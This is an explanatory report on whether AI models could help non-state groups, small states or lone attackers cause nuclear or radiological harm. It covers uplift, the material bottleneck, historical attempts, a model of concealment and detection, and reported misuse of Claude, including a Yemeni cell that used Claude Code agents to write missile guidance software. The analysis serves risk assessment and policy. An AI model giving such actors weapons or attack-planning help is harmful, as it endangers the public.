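# Can AI Help Smaller Actors Cause Nuclear Harm? The Concern and the Evidence

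## What nuclear harms are feared, and who counts as a smaller actor?

Some specialists in nuclear security and artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI systems could help people without a major state's resources steal nuclear material, sabotage a nuclear facility, spread radioactivity or build a crude weapon. They also worry about AI companies outside the few best-known laboratories, which usually have less money, fewer staff and less contact with governments when they test what their products can do.

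Most of these specialists expect AI to speed up old threats more than create new ones, according to *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a summary of a year of discussions with nuclear experts by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. The Forum calls its findings preliminary. Some of the evidence is not public. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum releases material on this subject only after experts have reviewed it, because publication could spread hazardous information.

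### Four harms

Writers on nuclear terrorism have long divided it into four types. The chapter *Meeting the Challenge* in Ferguson and Potter's *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism* gives the usual list: stealing and detonating a complete weapon, making a crude one from stolen or purchased material, attacking a nuclear installation, and dispersing radioactive material. A slightly different division suits the question of AI better. It groups stolen and home-made weapons together, because both cause a nuclear explosion, and makes the theft of material a separate category, because nuclear security exists largely to prevent it and a theft is an emergency whether or not a bomb follows.

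A **nuclear explosion** is by far the most destructive of the four. A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one from a state's arsenal can have the force of hundreds of thousands of tons of conventional explosive. A committee of the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, judged it highly unlikely in *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) that terrorists would get hold of such a weapon. An improvised device would be weaker and less predictable, and might fail or go off by accident, but in a major city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think a modern weapon is probably beyond any group acting without a government, but they do not rule out a crude one. In 1977, decades before AI chatbots, the US Congress's technology office wrote that a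 small group could possibly design a crude device if somebody supplied the material.

Such a group would lack *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and most experts regard access to it as the main bottleneck. **Theft of fissile material** causes no immediate deaths, but it is serious because it could make a weapon possible. It is also hard, since states keep most of this material in guarded facilities. Public statistics cover much more than this kind of theft. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. The count, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, includes unauthorized disposal as well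 as smuggling. The agency links only 359 of the cases, nearly 8 percent, to likely trafficking or malicious use. About 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material, a much wider category than material fit for a weapon.

**Sabotage of a facility** means damaging a nuclear plant so that it releases radiation. The 1986 Chernobyl accident indicates how severe the worst releases could be, since its radiation still has significant effects nearly forty years later. To cause such a release deliberately, an attacker would have to defeat the safety systems as well as the guards. The National Academies committee found that knowledgeable insiders have sabotaged nuclear sites, though rarely. In August 2014 somebody sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, which then shut down automatically. Investigators never identified the culprit. Attackers have also broken into the computer networks of nuclear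 facilities. In the few publicly reported cases that the committee reviewed, they took employee records, corporate data and non-sensitive technical data.

**Spreading radioactive material** requires no chain reaction and no fissile material. A *radiological weapon* may be a "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with explosives or by other means, or a hidden source that exposes passers-by to radiation. The technical barriers are much lower than for a nuclear weapon, and the material is easier to find because hospitals and industry use it. The harm is also smaller. A dirty bomb might close several city blocks for a long and costly cleanup, and the committee expected fear and economic loss to outweigh any deaths, which it could not rule out. In 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev gained attention by telling a Russian television crew where to find a small package of explosive and radioactive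 material in a Moscow park, though the package never went off.

More severe harms therefore tend to be less likely, and Ferguson and Potter already distinguished the most catastrophic forms of nuclear terrorism from the most likely ones. Much of the recent work on AI concerns the catastrophic forms. The Forum's experts named theft of weapon-usable material and successful sabotage as the gravest outcomes. Lackner and Kara's paper grew out of the same workshops and received Forum funding, so two of the main documents on the subject are not independent of each other. Lackner and Kara sensibly left out radioactive sources to keep the initial project manageable, but as a result the harm that the National Academies committee considered most likely has received less attention in this group's work.

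### Three meanings of "smaller"

In arguments about AI and nuclear risk, "smaller" may describe the user of a model, the company that made it or the model itself. People switch between these meanings without noticing, often in the same sentence.

Smaller *users* range from lone individuals to small states. Anders Breivik, who killed dozens of people in Norway in 2011, acted alone. He left a 1,500-page manifesto with about 30 pages on radiological and nuclear terrorism, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. As far as anyone knows, Breivik had only an interest in such terrorism. Al Qaeda had an organization, and it tried to steal material and recruit scientists. Both are *non-state actors*, people or groups acting without a government. A small state has territory,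 time and legal authority, and it may already own a reactor or nuclear material, in which case it has no guards to get past. A state might also help a group, which the National Academies committee thought would substantially raise the group's chances.

A smaller *developer* is an AI company that is less known than the few most prominent ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists Cohere's Command A and LG's EXAONE 4.0 among current language systems, alongside products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. LG is a very large consumer electronics company, so "less known" must refer to a company's standing in AI rather than its parent's wealth.

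A smaller *model* has fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and typically needs less computing power to run.

None of the three kinds of smallness implies another. A lone person can use a large company's model by opening an account. A large company can release a small model, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120b. A less-known company can train a large model if it can raise the money. So evidence about one kind of smallness does not carry over to the others. For example, an experiment in which beginners gained a lot from a model would be evidence about beginners and that model, but would not show whether less-known companies are careless.

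### Language models, hosted and open-weight

The AI systems in question are mostly *language models*, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Instead of writing out rules, developers start with a network of simple connected units, where a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. (Weights make up most of a model's parameters.) In the first stage, called pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

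In the next stage, post-training, developers reward the answers they want, penalize those they do not, and can also train the model to decline dangerous requests. The resulting model can explain, summarize, write computer code and plan. With access to tools such as a web browser, it can work as an *agent*, carrying out a series of steps with little supervision. It can also state falsehoods fluently, which is a particular problem for users who know too little to catch them. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called *frontier models*.

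A developer's control over a model depends largely on where the weights are. The weights of a *hosted* model stay on machines that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The company can watch for misuse, block an answer, close an account, or fix a fault for every user at once. An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer then cannot see what people do with it or recall it, and users can more easily remove its safeguards. Some arrangements fall in between, such as hosted models that customers can adapt to their own needs without holding the weights.

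Open release has benefits, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers with small budgets can examine and adapt a model they could not have afforded to train, and an organization with confidential data can keep it in-house. Openness is also separate from all three kinds of smallness, since well-known companies such as OpenAI and Meta have released open-weight models.

### Uplift and marginal risk

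Whether a model is dangerous depends on its *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The usual *baseline* for this comparison is what the person could do with an ordinary internet search.

If someone who has never repaired a bicycle needs ninety minutes to fix a slipping chain with a search engine and sixty with a language model, the model's uplift is thirty minutes. A bicycle mechanic would gain almost nothing from the same model. If the repair needs a new part and the shops are shut, the model won't help the beginner finish it. Uplift therefore depends on the model, the person, the task, the baseline, and whatever else the task requires besides advice. A correct and alarming answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of danger, because a search might have turned up the same thing. Researchers measure uplift in several ways, from expert review to trials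 that compare two groups of people.

*Marginal risk* applies the same comparison to society as a whole. It is the risk that one model adds beyond that of the tools and models already available. In the bicycle example, suppose a rival company releases a second assistant that is as good and as easy to get as the first. Its uplift over a search engine is still thirty minutes, but it adds nothing for people who already had the first one. A company could therefore say that its new model adds almost no risk while a critic says that it gives real help, and both could be right.

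*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models relative to existing technology. It applies the framework to published work on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds the research insufficient to determine how large the marginal risk is. Studies that seemed to contradict each other had often examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in the concept of marginal risk. If each release is acceptable as long as it is only a little riskier than the last, many releases can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody approved. The critic's comparison with plain internet search avoids this problem because its baseline stays fixed as models improve.

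### How states protect nuclear sites

For nuclear harm, the "whatever else" in the bicycle example is largely *nuclear security*, the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. Each state runs its own nuclear security, and the common benchmark is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which the agency is now revising.

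Two principles underlie the practice. *Defense in depth* means protecting a target with several independent layers, so that no single failure leaves it exposed. Cameras and alarms detect an intruder, barriers cause delay, and an armed force responds. The delay helps only if somebody has noticed the intruder and help is coming. Some layers apply to the staff, including psychological testing, observation of behavior, and rules that two or three people must be present for certain tasks. These layers matter because nearly every documented theft or act of sabotage whose details are known involved an insider, according to NTI.

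The *graded approach* means that protection becomes stricter as the possible consequences become worse. An international convention sorts nuclear material into categories by kind, enrichment and quantity, and weapon-usable material in significant amounts gets the strictest protection. Grading partly explains the pattern among the four harms, because a country can heavily guard a few stores of plutonium but not every hospital with a radiation source.

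Practice varies by country because governments decide how to act on the IAEA's recommendations. NTI expects that some of the countries now adopting nuclear energy for the first time will lack experienced regulators and an established security culture. It also counts AI among the changes that the 2011 text scarcely anticipated.

Nuclear security depends partly on secrecy. Operators withhold site layouts, transport schedules and security settings to make it harder for an attacker to choose a target or make a plan. Yet the civilian nuclear industry also publishes a great deal about how it runs its plants, because the public has an interest in knowing. The Frontier Model Forum observes that this openness may have carried less risk when readers had to request the documents and work through them by hand. A program that reads and combines documents quickly removes some of the protection that secrecy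 provides, but it doesn't change physical defenses such as fences and guards.

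## Which obstacles to a nuclear attack could AI lower?

A language model mostly supplies information, so its value to an attacker depends on how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge. Most specialists think this accounts for fairly little of the difficulty of causing a nuclear explosion. The hard part is getting the uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't provide. Experts who worry about AI generally accept this, but they worry that it could help someone get past the people and systems that protect the material.

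### The argument that material is the bottleneck

In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Bunn and Wier (2006) ranked a nuclear attack among the hardest things terrorists could attempt. But they saw little reason to be confident that a sophisticated group would fail to use a nuclear weapon if it got hold of one, or of enough material to make one.

The second half, which matters more for AI, implies that a capable group could already get the knowledge needed for a crude weapon in 2006, long before language models could answer questions. If so, a model that explains the same things more conveniently changes little for such a group, because the group still lacks the material for a weapon.

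Bunn and Wier relied partly on government studies. In 1998 the US Department of Defense concluded that a terrorist group with the nuclear material could probably produce a working improvised device. In November 2001 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged it a real possibility that al Qaeda could develop a crude one. Bunn later told Canada's parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that studies in several other countries had reached similar conclusions. Bunn also said that making the nuclear material took about 90 percent or more of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, while designing and building the bombs took the rest. He thought that making the material was beyond any plausible terrorist group, so a group would have to steal or buy it.

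Bunn said that even a group that already had the nuclear material would need good organization, some scientific knowledge, practical skills, and the ability to keep a project going for a long time. Bunn and Wier report that al Qaeda once tried to make nerve gas with only its own members' expertise and concluded that it had wasted its effort and money. Still, they thought that neither the group's structure of small cells nor the loss of its refuge in Afghanistan ruled out a nuclear project, because a team that already had the material might be very small and many places with weak government remained. These arguments show that a terrorist bomb is possible, but not how likely it is. The 2006 review essay *Nuclear Terrorism* argued that other writers had greatly exaggerated the danger of terrorists building a bomb from scratch.

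Recent work on AI has mostly kept the argument. In a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, combined a survey of specialists with interviews and a workshop. They divided weapons development into research, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery, and stressed that a program has to master every stage. AI could help with design, simulation and data analysis, they found, but it cannot produce weapons-usable material or replace hands-on experience. They summed up its effect on nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility": people who could already build one might do it faster, while people who could not would mostly still be unable to. (A state that can make its own material is in a different position from a group that has to steal it.)

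In its January 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum concluded that testing and strengthening the defenses of nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do. In biology or chemistry, testers can look for pieces of knowledge that are dangerous in themselves. Nuclear security has fewer of these, because the main bottleneck is access to material "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". The conclusion is convenient for an association of AI companies, since it gives much of the work to others. It also follows fairly directly from an argument that nuclear specialists were making two decades earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

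### What knowledge achieved in the past

The best evidence that design knowledge is obtainable comes from a secret American project of the 1960s. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory wanted to know whether an "Nth country", US analysts' term at the time for whichever country might next acquire nuclear weapons, could design one without access to secrets. In 1964 it gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and a third later replaced one of them. They could use only unclassified literature, and they had to communicate with their supervisors in writing to prevent accidental hints.

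The laboratory expected the Nth Country Experiment to last a year, but it took about three. In April 1967 the participants submitted their design for a hypothetical test, and after their final briefing they learned that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, adds several details that popular accounts often omit.

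The laboratory ranked the participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the summary report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also had a library, computer support and a steady salary. The most important limitation is that they produced only a design. The project assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories and a weapons factory. An appendix on costs identified plutonium production as the largest expense, with a typical estimate of $60 million for the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them. The running costs included the salaries of several hundred people, whereas two or three people were enough to produce the design.

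Bunn and Wier mention other demonstrations that are more vivid but weaker as evidence. In 1977 a Princeton undergraduate wrote a senior paper on bomb design. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave it an A, and the government then classified it, but the grade doesn't show that the design would have worked. Senator Joseph Biden reported in 2004 that the US weapons laboratories had built a crude device from legally available parts, leaving out the nuclear material, and had brought it to a secure Senate hearing room. Because the builders were professionals with decades of institutional experience, their success is weak evidence that a terrorist cell could do the same.

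Frank also said in briefings after the experiment that understanding was much harder to pass on than many people had assumed after the Second World War, when they believed that the secret of the bomb could fit on a few sheets of paper. Scholars now call what those sheets would leave out *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgment that people acquire by doing something, often alongside someone who already knows how, and never fully write down.

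The experiment therefore suggests that a model adds little for very good physicists, who managed with a library. It provides almost no evidence about people of ordinary ability, who might benefit much more from a patient and knowledgeable assistant. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that AI would help even these people. Many said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice. Bajema and Zarka also warned that models give wrong answers that a beginner cannot recognize. That warning dates from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is more out of date than the point about material. Bajema and Zarka also expected that robotics, or models with a much deeper grasp of science, could reduce the need for tacit knowledge.

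Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, wanted to kill and had plenty of resources, including money and high-level contacts in Russia. The Japanese cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that only its followers would survive a coming Armageddon. In the early 1990s, it began recruiting scientists and engineers to obtain nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), members approached Russian officials and scientists about buying a nuclear weapon, without success. They then turned to building one, looked into uranium mining in Australia, and searched the early internet for sensitive information on nuclear facilities in several countries. These efforts also failed. The cult put its resources into chemical weapons instead and released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

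RAND gives two reasons for Aum's failure to get a nuclear weapon. The leaders came to see how technically difficult it would be, and Russian officials would not sell them what they wanted. Only the second is purely a material bottleneck. The first suggests that knowledge and skill were obstacles even for a rich group with scientists, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that material is nearly the only obstacle. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) add that fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership held back Aum's engineering on both nuclear and chemical weapons. Better technical advice seems unlikely to have solved those problems, although frank advice might have shown the leaders sooner that the nuclear project was hopeless.

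Al Qaeda had a similar experience. In Sudan in the mid-1990s it tried to buy nuclear material and fell for swindles, including one involving "red mercury", a substance that fraudsters sold as a bomb ingredient. Later, in Afghanistan, it consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists. Documents that emerged after the 2001 invasion suggest strong interest and little progress. A modern chatbot could easily have warned al Qaeda about the swindles, so AI might save a group years of wasted effort, but it would not have given al Qaeda any real nuclear material to buy. RAND cautions that the public record on both groups is patchy and sometimes contradictory, and two failures are a small sample.

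### How AI might weaken the protection of the material

The strongest worry about AI starts from the same premise. If guarded material is all that a capable group lacks to make a crude weapon, then anything that makes the guards less effective matters a great deal, even if it has nothing to do with weapons physics. The same holds for sabotage, because a saboteur must reach the systems that prevent a release of radiation, even without taking anything away.

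The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum met with nuclear security experts and AI developers in July and October 2025 to discuss this question. Lackner and Kara, who summarized and built on the discussions, divide an attack into three phases. In *target selection*, the attacker decides where to attack. In *attack planning and skill building*, the attacker works out how to do it and learns the necessary skills or hires people who have them. *Execution* is the attack itself.

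Participants generally agreed that AI would help most in the first two phases, where gathering and processing information matters most. The main fear was that a model could connect scattered public documents about civilian nuclear sites quickly enough to help even a less capable attacker choose a better target, and so be more likely to succeed with familiar methods. Publishing less is one possible response, but it has drawbacks.

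The Frontier Model Forum groups the worrying capabilities a little differently, into combining information, planning complex operations, and deceiving people or systems. Cyber intrusion spans these groups. Lackner and Kara list it as both an attack in itself and support for a physical attack. It is also where a language model comes closest to providing the help by itself, since both the help and the target are digital.

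Deception deserves at least as much attention, because insiders appear so often in known cases of theft and sabotage. A convincing false message or a patient attempt to win over an employee can bypass physical barriers. The 32 specialists interviewed for NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* raised a similar concern about AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security, though the study dealt mainly with states' nuclear forces and only partly with terrorism.

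The participants saw the firmest limit on AI's help in the execution of an attack. Lackner and Kara write that an attacker will probably still need physical access to complete an attack at the highest-risk sites, though AI might support the people who go in.

Some of the experts also said the latest AI models might add little extra help, because software that searches large amounts of data already existed. This is a reasonable objection to blaming a particular new model, since its marginal risk depends on what people could already do with older tools. It is less reassuring to the operator of a nuclear site, who has to worry about every tool an attacker can use, old or new. There is also a difference between a search program that returns ten thousand pages and one that reads them and answers a question. The workshops could not establish how much that difference matters for an attacker, because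 they collected informed opinion rather than measurements, and much of the information that would settle the question is secret.

### An example with invented numbers

Whether these worries should change anyone's view of the bottleneck argument is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an attempt has three steps and succeeds only if all three do. *Preparation* works half the time. *Access* works once in a hundred tries. *Completion*, meaning whatever remains after access, works one time in five. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success at one leaves the odds of the others unchanged. The overall chance is then the three chances multiplied together:

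1/2 × 1/100 × 1/5 = 1/1,000

These numbers are made up and describe no real plot. Their purpose is to show how much a given kind of help could matter.

| Change | Overall chance of success | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| Preparation always works | 1 in 500 | 2 times |
| Completion always works | 1 in 200 | 5 times |
| Preparation and completion both always work | 1 in 100 | 10 times |
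| Access works 2 times in 100 | 1 in 500 | 2 times |
| Access always works | 1 in 10 | 100 times |

If a step succeeds with chance *p*, making it certain multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/*p*. Perfecting preparation, which already works half the time, can therefore at most double the overall chance, while perfecting access, which works one time in a hundred, could raise it a hundredfold. If access stays at one in a hundred, the overall chance can't exceed that, however much the other steps improve. Defense in depth works by the same arithmetic, because each independent layer multiplies the attacker's chance by another fraction.

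This is the bottleneck argument in numbers, and it explains why a specialist can see a model answer physics questions correctly and stay fairly calm. But the table also supports the opposing view, because raising access from one in a hundred to two in a hundred doubles the overall chance, exactly as much as perfecting preparation does. The attacker would still fail at that step 98 times out of 100, and outside observers would be unlikely to notice the change. AI could therefore matter by making theft somewhat less unlikely, even if theft remained hard. The chance of access has room to rise a hundredfold, but that is no evidence that it will rise at all.

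The example also treats the steps as independent, when real steps depend on each other. A better plan improves the odds of getting in, which is what the Vienna participants feared about target selection. If perfect preparation also raised the chance of getting in to two in a hundred, the overall chance would be four times the original instead of twice. Dependence can also make better preparation less useful. Groups that prepare badly may fail at everything else too because they are careless or badly led, in which case better preparation would help them very little. Aum Shinrikyo may have been such a group.

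AI may also help with several steps at once, in which case modest gains multiply. Suppose it raises the chance of success at preparation from 1 in 2 to 3 in 4, at access from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, and at completion from 1 in 5 to 2 in 5. The overall chance then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, even though access and completion both remain unlikely. Evaluators who test each step separately might find three modest improvements and miss the sixfold overall increase.

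Finally, the calculation covers a single attempt. If AI makes people more confident, more of them may try. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly 1 percent for ten attempts and 5 percent for fifty, even if nobody's skill improves. The newcomers might well be less capable than the people who would have tried anyway, and each failed attempt gives the police another chance to notice. Bajema and Zarka complain that writers on AI concentrate on capability and neglect intent, although a threat requires both. They were mostly urging caution about alarming claims, but their point can also be a reason for concern, because a change in how many people want to try could matter more than a change in their skill.

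*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) presents a serious version of this kind of calculation. Its inputs included two plausible nuclear terrorist groups and a 30 percent chance per year that each would try to acquire a weapon or material, according to BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*. With one set of values that Bunn considered plausible, the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years was 29 percent. These figures imply that somewhat more than one attempt in twenty would end in an attack, far above the one in 1,000 invented here.

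Two decades without such an attack count somewhat against the higher estimates but do not refute them, since an event with a 29 percent chance usually does not happen. Informed observers at the time put the risk over a decade at anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, and Bunn did not claim that a model could remove the uncertainty, only that it could make people state their assumptions. The political scientist John Mueller, whom a reply from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the most vocal skeptic, thought the likelihood of a terrorist atomic bomb "vanishingly small". Because estimates of the risk before AI differ so widely, nobody can expect to see AI's effect in the historical record. Whether the chance of success per attempt is one in 1,000 or four in 1,000, the record would most likely show no attacks.

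### Why radiological harm is different

The bottleneck argument is much weaker for a radiological weapon, because radioactive sources are much easier to get than fissile material. Of the incidents reported to the IAEA since 1993, 60 percent involved radioactive material other than nuclear material, according to Physics Today, and most of what went missing came from industrial, medical or analytical equipment. Nuclear Engineering International, citing the same database, reports 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material. By contrast, most seizures of material potentially usable in a nuclear weapon involved grams, and the last that involved kilograms was in 1994. The contrast is large, although governments report voluntarily and the figures omit incidents they did not detect or chose not to report.

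In the example, attempts to obtain material might now succeed half the time instead of once in a hundred. Making them always succeed would then at most double the overall chance of success. If the remaining difficulty were knowing what to do with the material, and that step worked one time in ten, good advice could raise the overall chance tenfold. So AI could plausibly raise the risk of radiological harm by a larger proportion than the risk of a nuclear explosion, even though the worst radiological outcome is much less severe.

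As of September 2026, there had been no radiological or nuclear terrorist attack, according to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026). The lack of radiological attacks is puzzling because radioactive sources are so much easier to get. Perhaps the people who might have carried one out lacked the knowledge, in which case AI could remove a real obstacle. Or perhaps few of them wanted to, since guns and explosives are easier to obtain and control and have often killed more people than more exotic weapons. The thieves in the IAEA's records seem mostly to have wanted money.

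The second explanation fits better with how violent people have used AI so far. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and Breaking Defense reports that Islamic State members have consulted AI about homemade bombs. In both cases, people sought help with weapons that terrorists already use. If lack of interest has prevented radiological attacks, better information will not remove that obstacle, although a group that became interested would face fewer barriers than one that wanted a nuclear bomb.

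## Does AI help small states and armed groups more than lone attackers?

There is reason to expect AI to help most where actors already have money, staff and equipment, because they can act on technical advice. A lone attacker given the same answer as a government would still lack the laboratories and engineers needed to use it. Bajema and Zarka express much the same idea with the phrase "efficiency, not accessibility".

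Whether the claim is true depends partly on what "adds most" means. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small state has a 1 in 10 chance of completing some weapons project, a lone attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and AI doubles both. The proportional increase is the same, but the state's chance rises by ten percentage points and the attacker's by a thousandth of a point. The state therefore accounts for nearly all the added danger unless there are thousands of such attackers for every such state.

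AI should most help an actor that has a workshop and a budget but too few people who know a particular job. A small state or an organized armed group fits that description better than a lone attacker or a major power does. A major power gains little from a chatbot because it already has its own specialists.

The answer also depends on the field. Hacking requires little more than a computer, and AI seems to have helped small actors there a great deal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's language model Claude, describes an activist with stolen credentials, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy. Each sustained attacks on many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. Biology falls somewhere in between. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that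 biological threats, unlike nuclear and radiological ones, need only commonly available laboratory equipment. The claim is therefore most plausible where equipment and material are scarce, and a nuclear explosive is the extreme case. It is less convincing for planning a theft or sabotage, where Lackner and Kara think AI could significantly help even a less capable actor.

### A model of hiding and detection

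Unlike a terrorist group, a state that can make its own fissile material mainly has to worry about other countries discovering its weapons program. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, most states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear facilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) ask what happens to this arrangement if AI helps both the states hiding a weapons program and the inspectors and intelligence agencies looking for one.

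AI might help hide a nuclear program by replacing some of the scarce experts it needs and, together with other new technology, making it smaller and less conspicuous. AI can also help analysts search satellite images and trade records for signs of a program, or tell an earthquake from a nuclear test. Companies keep improving general-purpose AI because customers pay for it, whatever the effect on nuclear weapons. Detection depends on government funding, and governments have tended to improve it in bursts after a scare. For example, inspectors got broader powers after the discovery in 1991 of a large secret program in Iraq that they had mostly missed.

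Allison and Herzog turn this into a model with two scores. The hiding score starts at 20 and the detection score at 50. The hiding score rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, which stands in for physical limits such as the amount of material a program has to process. The detection score rises in two steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. The *gap* is the hiding score minus the detection score, so it begins at −30. It determines the chance of detecting a secret program:

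chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The 0.10 is a minimum, because some chance of discovery always remains. Under the formula, detection drops quickly as the detectors lose their lead, from 89 percent of programs when they are five points ahead to 21 percent when they are five points behind.

The model also needs a rate of attempts. Allison and Herzog assign a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret program to each of about ten technologically advanced states that have mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel but have not built weapons, for a total of 0.05 attempts a year. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and summing over ten years gives the expected number of undetected attempts.

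They run the model at three speeds. The technologies that help hiding double about every three years in "Limited AI", every 25 months in "Disruptive AI", and every seven months in "Transformative AI". They then test two changes. One is a "moonshot", a crash program that raises the detection score by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. The other is opportunism, in which states that would not have dared to try may do so once hiding becomes clearly easier, and the rate of attempts can rise to as much as four times its starting level. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. The column on when detectors fall behind comes from the model's equations with ordinary upgrades.

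| Scenario | Detectors fall behind after | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

A short calculation reproduces most of these results. After the detectors fall behind, the share of attempts they catch soon drops close to its 10 percent floor. With 0.05 attempts a year and about 90 percent of them undetected, that makes about 0.045 undetected attempts a year. In the Limited AI scenario, this lasts for the final 3.7 years of the decade, which gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts and a 16 percent chance of at least one. Without opportunism, the results therefore depend almost entirely on when the detectors fall behind and on the assumed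 rate of attempts.

The same shortcut explains why the moonshot does so little in the fastest scenario. It postpones the change of lead from about 13 months to about 17, a small delay over ten years. At slower speeds it delays the change by years. Allison and Herzog therefore recommend improving detection early, and they find that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. If AI improves at the fastest rate, they think it would help more to control the technology, for instance through export controls or limits on the release of model weights, and to give states fewer reasons to want a bomb, for instance through security guarantees.

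Allison and Herzog present their model as a way to structure the problem and say that some of its most influential settings rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". That caution is warranted, because the moonshot's near-perfect result in the Limited AI scenario depends partly on the ten-year cutoff. By then the detectors' lead has shrunk to about two points, and without another upgrade it would disappear about four months later. One of the sensitivity claims also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 percent would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6 percent, which weakens their advice to treat the floor as one of the two most effective things to improve.

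Two simplifications matter more for policy. In the model, a program can be detected only when it begins, whereas a real program lasts for years and gives inspectors many chances to find it. An undetected attempt may also still fail to produce a weapon, so the 76 percent in the table is not the chance that another country gets the bomb. In addition, the seven-month doubling comes from measurements of general AI abilities, and there is no particular reason to expect the ability to hide an industrial plant to improve at the same rate.

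The model is weaker evidence for the claim about resources than it may look, because it assumes its states already have the expertise and includes no poor states or armed groups to compare them with. Allison and Herzog do discuss an objection from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs, as they often have before. They reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most countries will already have people who are good at using it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. That is a fair reply about software, but it applies less to industrial equipment, which a country can't staff with hobbyists.

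### Missile software in northern Yemen

The clearest public case of people using a commercial model for weapons work involves missiles. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen with three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, a very fast weapon that can maneuver as it descends. The cell used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, "in place of human software engineers" to develop the software that steers and stabilizes a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's work.

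The cell test-fired the guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the cell went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, but acknowledges that it had only a limited view of the overall program.

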